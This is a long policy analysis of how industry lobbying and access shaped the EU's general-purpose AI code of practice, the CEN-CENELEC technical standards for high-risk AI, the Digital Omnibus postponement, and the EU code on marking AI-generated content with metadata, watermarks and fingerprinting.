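| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Company decides | Company decides |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Company must consider | Company decides | Company decides |
| Privacy violations | Company may add | Company must consider | Company decides | Company decides |

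The first draft also listed the automation of AI research as a separate mandatory risk, which the second draft merged into loss of control.

Critics said that the third draft made protection against abuse material voluntary, but the change across the drafts was more gradual. In the first draft, the drafters only asked participants how the list should address abuse material and intimate images. The second put both on a list of "additional risks for consideration", which signatories would "commit to considering". The third renamed that list "other types of risks for potential consideration". Neither risk was ever on the mandatory list, so of the three risks, only discrimination lost a place there.

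The drafters also rewrote the entry on manipulation. In the second draft, it covered "risks to fundamental rights or democratic values", with election interference as an example. In the third, it covered the "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" that causes significant harm on a large scale. The examples now included fraud and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics, but not election interference. The drafters moved risks to democratic processes to the list for potential consideration.

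The final text kept the same four mandatory risks. An appendix mentions non-discrimination, privacy, abuse material and intimate images among the wider types of risk that a signatory must consider when compiling its own list. The signatory then judges which of the listed risks are systemic for its model, so the regulated firm makes the first decision about whether it has to do anything more about them.

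In their note on the third draft, the experts called the removed risks serious but said they were better addressed through other rules. They mentioned the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. This argument has some merit, because when a model is used to screen job applicants, the harm occurs within a hiring system, and the Act has separate rules for such systems.

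Opponents replied that this shifts the work to the companies that build products on a model, even though those companies did not train it and may know little about its biases. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also gives discrimination and privacy as examples. In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) added that the code would diverge from the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which includes risks to fundamental rights.

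Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern". The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them.

### The duty to use outside evaluators

The second provision concerns who tests a model before release. A company that tests its own model has a reason to find it safe, so the drafters wanted independent experts involved from the start. Under the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other evaluators. The drafters acknowledged that the evaluation industry was immature and asked when outside testing would be unnecessary.

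Some participants wanted stricter requirements for outside testing, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few evaluators, that outside testing could be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the clause might become a system of official approval before release.

The second draft limited the duty to use an outside evaluator to "a subset of the systemic risks". A company needed one for a risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself, or if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market. If it looked for a qualified evaluator in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The drafters also made clear that companies could disagree with an evaluator's conclusions. They said they made the changes to address providers' concerns.

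The third draft made part of the duty stricter. From 2 November 2025, signatories would have to obtain outside assessments for "all systemic risks identified", unless the model was safely derived from another or "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on the market. If a new model were much better than its predecessors at hacking but no better at anything else, the second draft would have let a company with enough expertise limit the outside assessment to hacking. Under the third, the model would not count as similarly safe, so outsiders would have to assess every risk the company had identified.

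The third draft also required a company to search harder for an assessor, including through a public call lasting at least two weeks. If the company found none, it had to count the missing assessment as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

Providers still gained something from this draft. It gave them until November to find evaluators and let them reject any evaluator who would not agree to protect confidential information, even if this left them with none. The drafters also assured them that the AI Office would not necessarily be the evaluator.

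The final text kept the duty to get outside evaluation, with two exemptions, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption gives companies little reason to help the evaluation industry grow. But the duty is firmer than the one in the second draft, and much firmer than the voluntary evaluation some participants wanted.

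The joint letter from civil society groups pointed out that the list of mandatory risks affected outside evaluation, because the third draft required it only for risks that the provider itself had identified. When the drafters took discrimination off the list, they also removed the guarantee that an outsider would test for it. A request to change the list was indirectly a request to narrow the evaluators' work, although the clause on evaluators had become stricter.

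### Matching the changes to requests

The closest match between a company's request and the code's text concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU member states. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move to the optional risks, and the third draft moved it there.

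The change meets most of the conditions for showing influence. The earlier text made assessing the risk of discrimination mandatory, the request was specific, the drafters granted it in the next draft, and the companies gained because they had one fewer risk to assess. It is unclear whether the drafters would have made the change anyway, since their legal reason may have been the real one. In their note on the list, they credit feedback for only one change, the return from "loss of human oversight" to the original name "loss of control", and do not mention who wanted discrimination removed.

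The two companies sent these papers to national governments, whose representatives met the chairs and sat on the AI Board, which had to approve the code along with the Commission. Anyone who read only the survey responses could have missed the papers. The public knows of the request because somebody leaked them.

Meta's paper is weaker evidence of influence. The company called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Any softening of the text would fit that complaint, so the paper shows that Meta applied pressure, but not which clause changed because of it.

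The strongest lobbying seems to have concerned copyright. The second draft required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, and Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft only required companies to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output also replaced a ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright. One person at a non-profit told the investigators that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

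The drafters' own notes record further changes that providers had asked for:

- Under the first draft, companies would send the AI Office a safety report before releasing a model. Providers feared that this would amount to a request for approval, and the second draft made the report due at the time of release.
- The second draft required two kinds of review of a company's safety framework, each with its own deadlines. Providers complained of paperwork. The third draft dropped the review of whether the company had followed its framework, and made the other due every 12 months instead of every six, unless something important changed sooner.
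- The second draft required access to released models for outside researchers to be "non-restrictive". The third accepted access through a programming interface and let companies set stricter criteria for sensitive models.

One of the largest concessions was on publication. The second draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The drafters noted that this was already common industry practice, yet the third draft required publication only where necessary to assess and reduce risk. The drafters said they wanted to align the code better with the Act, and the notes do not present the change as a response to anybody.

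Other groups also won changes. Participants who wanted clearer standards for outside evaluators got rules on expertise, access and time in the third draft. Researchers got free credits for testing released models. The second draft suggested that researchers could publish their findings 60 days after notifying the company, and the third cut this to at most 30 days in most cases.

Some of these gains did not last. At the request of various participants, the second draft set out the main duties under the EU's whistleblowing law, such as acknowledging a report within seven days. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced this to promises not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities and to remind workers each year of the AI Office's mailbox. The loss was small because the law applies whether or not the code repeats it.

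The changes between the second and third drafts favoured providers overall, but the drafters didn't accept everything providers asked for. They usually accepted complaints about paperwork but rejected a request to make outside evaluation voluntary.

### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies used "structural advantages" in the process to weaken the code. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected this in Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, saying that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels".

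The second half of that answer is hard to reconcile with the drafts, whose opening statements list "provider workshops" as a channel separate from the surveys and working groups. The Commission would have had a stronger reply if it had defended the workshops. The Act gives providers a role in writing the code, and Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all of them. Civil society, academics and others may support the process, but the AI Office does not have to include them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access to the drafters.

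Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by number, since only a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office approved, or about 8%, were invited to the provider workshops. But the number of organisations is a poor measure of influence when those 30 could talk to the drafters and the rest mostly voted on questions. The workshops did have a practical purpose, because drafters need to ask developers whether a test is feasible, and that is hard to do in a discussion among hundreds of people. The workshops would have been easier to defend if the AI Office had circulated the minutes, because other participants could then have challenged what providers said.

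The investigators also questioned the choice of consultants. The Commission had hired a consortium of the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank, to support the AI Office. Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working on the code. Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and membership cost €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

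Insiders said that the consortium prepared meetings, managed contacts with participants, and reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks because a summary can leave out an argument without anyone noticing. The investigators showed that the consultants had ties and an opportunity to slant the summaries, but they found no example of a slanted summary.

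EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its independence. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied EU policies on conflicts of interest, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. He asked whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and neither the Commission nor the other two firms had replied by the time the investigators published. The same conflict-of-interest question is the subject of a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions, but its recommendations are not binding.

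Political pressure may explain some of the changes as well as access does. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, the US vice-president JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI. At the same summit, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". In April, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. The letter came after the third draft, so it cannot have caused the change to the list of risks. Virkkunen's promise came before that draft, so the independent experts drafting the code could have known what the Commission wanted without meeting a lobbyist.

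### Signatures and enforcement

Companies can refuse to sign a voluntary code, which gives them influence they lack over an ordinary regulation. The code would have looked like a failure if the largest developers had not signed. One civil society representative told the investigators that without the companies the code would be "a massive waste of resources", and that officials would therefore give them "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argued that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by the signatures of large US companies.

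Meta threatened most openly not to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati write that it announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The difference matters because only a conditional refusal leaves room for bargaining. Meta did not sign, although the third draft met many of the industry's demands.

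In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft had earlier lobbied against parts of the second draft. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in other ways. Apple and Hugging Face, which were on the reported list for the provider workshops, are not listed as signatories.

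The officials had more bargaining power than their efforts to get companies to sign the code suggest. The Act binds every provider that sells in the EU, and the Commission can give a code general validity through a further legal act. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could therefore have adopted a stricter code without the companies' agreement. They also expected US courts to treat a refusal to follow the code as evidence of negligence, but no case has tested this.

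The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The taskforce gives regulated firms another way to influence how the code is interpreted, and companies that refused to sign have no seat as signatories.

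Enforcement powers have been in force for only two months, which is too short a time to judge whether the concessions weakened the code in practice. The most informative evidence would be the model reports, in which each company must explain how it selected its systemic risks. These would show whether any company chose to assess discrimination or abuse material when it did not have to. The AI Office receives these reports in full, but the public may see only summaries.

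### How much room "systemic risk" left

The drafters began without an agreed meaning of systemic risk, and the first draft listed the criteria for it as an open question. In the second draft, the AI Office added a box saying that the term must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign the code, and that parts of the draft's list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. The drafters were therefore interpreting a legal term while negotiating with the companies it would bind.

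The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides of the dispute over discrimination. A risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and must threaten something on the Act's list, such as fundamental rights. CDT's strongest point was that discrimination meets the second condition, while the drafters emphasised the first. Less capable models also discriminate, and some can produce abuse material, so on a strict reading neither risk is specific to advanced models. But Recital 110 mentions discrimination as an example, which suggests that the legislators did not intend this reading. A sentence in the Act settling the point would have removed the best legal argument for the change.

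A clear definition of the harm was not enough to keep a risk on the original list, however. The drafters removed illegal discrimination, one of the better-defined harms because courts have applied laws against it for decades. They kept loss of control, which is among the least settled, although nobody has measured how often it would happen and researchers disagree about which tests would detect it.

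Existing company practice may help explain this. The second draft listed "established practice" among the considerations that the drafters had used to choose the mandatory risks, meaning that providers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. Developers' voluntary safety policies had concentrated on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI, and the first draft named the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges, among its sources. This resembles the agenda-setting that the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described. Weapons, hacking and loss of control are serious risks, and the companies' tests for them are often the only ones available, but risks that companies had not chosen to test for were at a disadvantage from the start.

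The code sets no common threshold for how much risk is too much. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk into its safety framework and compares its results with them. A company therefore did not need to win an argument over the threshold during the drafting, because it would set its own afterwards. The precautions depend on a similar judgement. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the final text, often expects signatories to adopt at least the "state of the art". The third draft had defined that term partly by "relevant industry consensus" and allowed the AI Office to confirm a method or rule it out.

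Corporate Europe Observatory traces the vagueness to the negotiations on the Act in December 2023. It says negotiators weakened most of the binding obligations on general-purpose models and left safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code. If that is right, the companies achieved their most important success before the first draft of the code.

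## European technical standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Commission has asked two private organisations to work out the details in technical standards: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical products. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, publishes neither its minutes nor a list of its members, so influence is harder to trace here than in the code of practice for general-purpose models.

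### What businesses wanted in 2020

The Commission first asked the public about these duties in 2020, in a consultation on a White Paper that set out options for an AI law. It received 1,216 contributions between February and June. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 of them in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. They left out 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Businesses and their associations made up 40% of the sample.

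Respondents rated statements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Six questions covered worries about AI, such as danger to safety or discriminatory outcomes, and another six covered mandatory requirements, such as those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and used a regression to estimate the typical score for each type of respondent.

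| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institution | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted less regulation, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies wanted about as much regulation as other businesses. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The predicted business score for mandatory requirements was about 4.1 in those countries, compared with 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors.

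These scores probably overstate the agreement. Respondents rated how important each requirement was, but not how strict it should be or who should check compliance. A company could give human oversight a 5 and still oppose every demanding version of it. The written comments showed more disagreement. DigitalEurope, a technology lobby group, wanted to avoid burdensome requirements for companies that operate in global markets. PICUM, which campaigns for undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance instead of the company itself.

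The Act is closer to the businesses' position on that last point, since it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) calls this an important win for industry lobbying, but the consultation alone cannot show that the comments caused it. Most of the requirements in the questionnaire reappear in the Act under similar headings, so the Commission had chosen the headings before anybody answered. The argument about what companies must do under each heading moved to the standards.

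### From a general duty to a test

Since 1985, EU product laws have often stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The law might require, for example, that a toy not catch fire easily. The standard would specify the flame, how long to hold it against the toy and how fast the toy may burn, so that two laboratories get the same result.

The European Commission sends a request to the standards organisations, whose experts write a draft. Anyone interested can comment on the draft through a national standards body, and the national bodies then vote. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that disagrees must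 prove that the product does not comply.

As with the code of practice, companies may show compliance in another way, but then they lose this protection. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

The European Commission described its checklist for reviewing AI standards in a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should apply to the product's design and properties, not to the company's competence or resources.

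CEN and CENELEC accepted the AI request in May 2023. It covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedure for assessing conformity.

### How experts join the committee

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, usually after paying a membership fee. They write the drafts in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts, after agreeing on a position with their members at home.

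A small German company can join DIN, the German standards body, but a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about meetings where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Companies can also hire consultants, who do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Consultancies themselves benefit from standards that are difficult to follow, because these bring them customers.

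The few national bodies that publish their membership show similar proportions. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch AI committee and more than half of the French one. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. (Britain still takes part in European standard-setting despite leaving the EU.)

EU law gives four groups a right to be represented in standards work, and the Commission funds their work on standards for all products, including AI. On average, it gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). None of the four can vote, but Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and ETUC chairs a group on inclusiveness.

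The Commission reportedly tried to limit foreign influence by leaving ETSI, the third European standards organisation, out of the request, because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Some of the same companies then joined JTC 21 through the national bodies. At least three national delegations regularly have a Microsoft employee as their head. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but the post helps in arguing for a position before it is agreed.

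### Two counts of the membership

Corporate Europe Observatory had to identify the members itself, by searching LinkedIn for "JTC21" and adding people whom others had named online as participants. It found 143 people: 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The article gives no category for the other 29. Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the total. More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for US corporations, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

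The count is incomplete, as the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in January 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason why some professions would report their membership more often than others, but consultants may be over-represented on LinkedIn because they look for clients there.

JTC 21's secretariat did not respond when the investigators asked for a list. The committee's inclusiveness group sent its own questionnaire to members in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a members-only platform. In January 2025, Commission officials had acknowledged in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority.

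Both counts could be roughly right if they classified consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the first count were classed as independents, the companies' share would fall from 55% to 38% with the same participants. Outsiders cannot check this without the questionnaire's categories and response rate. A trade union representative chaired the group that ran the questionnaire, so the group had little reason to favor industry.

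Who does the work probably matters more than either figure. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty of its members follow the work and at most five write. For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended JTC 21 meetings and interviewed 16 of its experts, who described a general shortage of people able to write AI standards. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis that also draws on interviews with the committee, found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money.

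Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients, as the Commission does for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude the companies whose technical knowledge the standards need. This is a good reason not to ban companies from the committee, but a weak reason to withhold their names. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman wrote that important questions about transparency remained.

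### Bias, from the Act to a draft

Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative". The article does not specify how much bias is acceptable.

James Davenport, who leads the JTC 21 working group on data, outlined the draft standard in his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline has sections on how bias appears in AI systems, requirements for managing it, a "process for assessing bias in datasets", and methods for reducing bias in raw data and in the labels people attach to it. Another section, "measures of bias", carries the note "help welcomed". The outline still lacked a settled way of measuring bias, though later drafts may have added one.

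Under a standard of this form, a company shows compliance by documenting that it followed the steps. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, warned that the harm might remain even if a company ticked every box. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that a focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

It is unclear who wanted this form, because the working documents are confidential. Hallensleben said that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. But Gornet's explanation does not depend on lobbying. Standards organisations keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values, and the committee has to write rules for many different products. A limit on bias that suited a medical scanner might make no sense for a credit score.

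The missing measure also gives interested parties a chance to influence the standard. Shrishak said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point.

### The dispute over quality management

There is better evidence of a request concerning Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. An expert who sits on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. If the Act had relied on ISO/IEC 42001, companies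 that already followed it would have had little more to do in Europe.

Other experts objected that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. The two texts also define risk differently. The international standard covers risks to the organisation, which a company may weigh against opportunities and profit, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants and few of them are likely to sue, the risk is small for the company but large for the applicants, so whether the company needs to fix the tool depends on which definition it uses.

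The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission also ruled that 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. By October 2025 the committee had a separate draft, prEN 18286, whose title includes the phrase "EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The request therefore failed, at least in its original form. The opponents' best argument came from the Act's wording, which specified whose risk counted. The evidence that large US companies made the request comes from one anonymous participant, although the Commission has confirmed the objections to the standard.

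International texts have influenced the committee's work less visibly. In Corporate Europe Observatory's analysis, more than a third of the standards under development were highly or very highly similar to international ones. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI by mid-2025, most of which came from the international organisations. A European request to change a draft may come too late to affect choices made in an international committee, where civil society is even less represented.

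### Why a fundamental right is hard to test

The AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. This is difficult because measures of fairness can conflict. For example, a hypothetical system screens 100 men and 100 women for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified by the employer's criteria. If the system makes no mistakes, it passes every qualified person, but women pass at only 60% of the men's rate.

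If the standard instead requires equal pass rates and the employer still wants 80 people, the system must pass 40 men and 40 women, which means turning away 10 qualified men and accepting 10 unqualified women. A standard that gave qualified men and qualified women the same chance of passing would rule out this result, because 10 of the 50 qualified men fail while every qualified woman passes. It would allow the first result, which a standard requiring equal pass rates would rule out. Both tests are reproducible, so the Commission's checklist does not help to choose between them. The test based on qualified applicants also assumes that the employer's criteria are fair, when they may themselves be discriminatory.

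EU discrimination law sets no numerical threshold that determines whether a practice is lawful. A practice that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Whether it is necessary depends on the job and the employer's alternatives. For this reason, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that a standard cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, which depends on context and must be assessed by a judge.

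Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", but leaves open what counts as acceptable. Veale and Borgesius pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that this decision is a choice about values, and that consumer groups lack the resources to take part in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, expected that neither the Act nor the standards would answer the hardest legal and political questions.

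A standard can still be useful by requiring a company to report pass rates and error rates for each group, say which it tried to equalise and explain why. This would document a process, but it would also give a judge or regulator figures to examine. A provider needs sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to produce some of these figures, and data protection law restricts its use. In 2026 the EU extended the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

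### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act before most of the Act's high-risk duties had begun. Technical standards for those duties had been due by 30 April 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in February 2026 the Commission still had no finished AI standard to approve, although the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

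The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed. Duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery begin on 2 August 2028.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the reason given for the postponement was that companies should have standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. The Commission could instead have written its own "common specifications", which Article 41 of the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was worried about the delay but had no plans to use this power, because standards reflect the consensus of industry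 and society. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

Businesses wanted more time, but their requests are harder to match to the text than those on the code of practice. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that companies, which it does not name, were concerned about the August 2026 date because standards and guidelines were lacking. The most specific evidence from before the proposal is in the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. These organisations would have had about six months to apply the standards and needed at least twelve.

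The new date fits that estimate. If the first standards appear at the end of 2026 and the Commission approves them quickly, providers of stand-alone systems will have a little under a year to apply them. But the interviewees were describing a problem, and legislators could have reached a similar date by looking at the committee's calendar. All providers of high-risk systems gained from the delay, including small firms with little influence over JTC 21, so knowing who benefited does not help to identify who caused it. The delay also deprived the people these systems assess of 16 months of protection.

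It is also unclear how much outsiders could comment on the Omnibus proposal. According to The Good Lobby's *Record high complaints to the European Ombudsman*, the Ombudsman has criticised the Commission for failing to justify the urgency of certain laws and for poorly documenting why it bypassed public consultation. This criticism is a reason to examine how the Commission prepared the Omnibus, but it does not prove that the Commission skipped a step in this case.

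Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work in the international committees. The dispute over 42001 did delay the quality management standard by more than a year. Progress may also have been slow because the committee was short of experts, had to write standards about rights for the first time, and accepted the Commission's request before the Act was final. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

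More time may reduce companies' advantage in shaping the standards. Gornet (2024), in *Regulation through standardisation*, argued that the tight schedule was likely to strengthen industrial and international influence on them. A company with a team can meet a short deadline, but a union official or academic with a few hours a week can do more with a longer one. A group of academics has proposed a larger change, in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of some standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

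## Labelling rules for AI-generated content in the EU and India

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses such a system to publish a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. The European Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, as it had for general-purpose models, without waiting for technical standards on marking. The experts had to choose among techniques developed by some of the companies that submitted comments.

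### What each technique can detect

A visible label is a caption or icon showing viewers that content is AI-generated. People can add one without buying anything, but cropping can remove it, and anyone who wants to deceive viewers will leave it off.

Signed metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. The company records that AI made the content and adds a cryptographic signature, which lets software detect later changes to the record. The record is precise but easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without it. Plain text has nowhere to store one. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its founders include Adobe and Microsoft, and Google and OpenAI joined later. Anyone can use the specification, but companies sell the editing software and signing certificates that work with it.

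An invisible watermark changes the content itself in ways that software can detect but people don't notice. In an image, the changes are spread across many pixels, so some can survive cropping or compression. Google has its own watermark, SynthID, and firms such as Digimarc sell watermarking to others. A detector usually works only for one company's watermark, so whoever holds the detection key controls who can check for it.

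Watermarking text is harder. In one common design, a secret key divides the words a model could choose next into two halves, and the software nudges the model towards one half. Ordinary text contains the favoured words about half the time, so a passage of 200 words has about 100. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the passage has about 130, and a count that high occurs by chance in fewer than one ordinary passage in 50,000. In a passage of 20 words, the same watermark produces about 13 favoured words, and about one ordinary passage in eight has at least that many. Paraphrasing weakens the signal because it replaces favoured words with others.

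With fingerprinting, a company stores a short description of each image or recording it generates and compares later files with the collection. With logging, a method that suits text, it stores the output itself. Both methods work even after someone strips the metadata, but they find only content from companies that kept records. They also raise privacy problems, and the collection grows with every user. Only the company that runs the generator sees all its output, so an outside vendor can supply the matching software but not the records.

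Forensic detectors, sold by companies such as GPTZero and Reality Defender, look for statistical traces of AI in the content, so they do not need a mark. They can in principle catch content from companies that do not mark it, but they make more mistakes. None of these techniques can show that an unmarked picture is genuine.

### Three versions of the EU code

The experts started work only in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 187 written submissions. They published *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) in December, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026, and the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) in June. The table shows what each version required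 of companies that provide generative AI.

| Technique | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required | Required | Required |
| Invisible watermark | Required | Required, except in very short text | Required, except in very short text |
| Additional watermark that anyone can read | Not included | Required for audio, images and video | One of four options for connecting detectors |
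| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |
| Marking by the developer of the underlying model | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Marks built into the weights of open models | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Forensic detection | Required of model developers | Optional | Optional |
| Record of each step in making and editing the content | Required where feasible | Encouraged | Encouraged |
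| Button for adding a visible label | Required, on by default | Encouraged | Encouraged |

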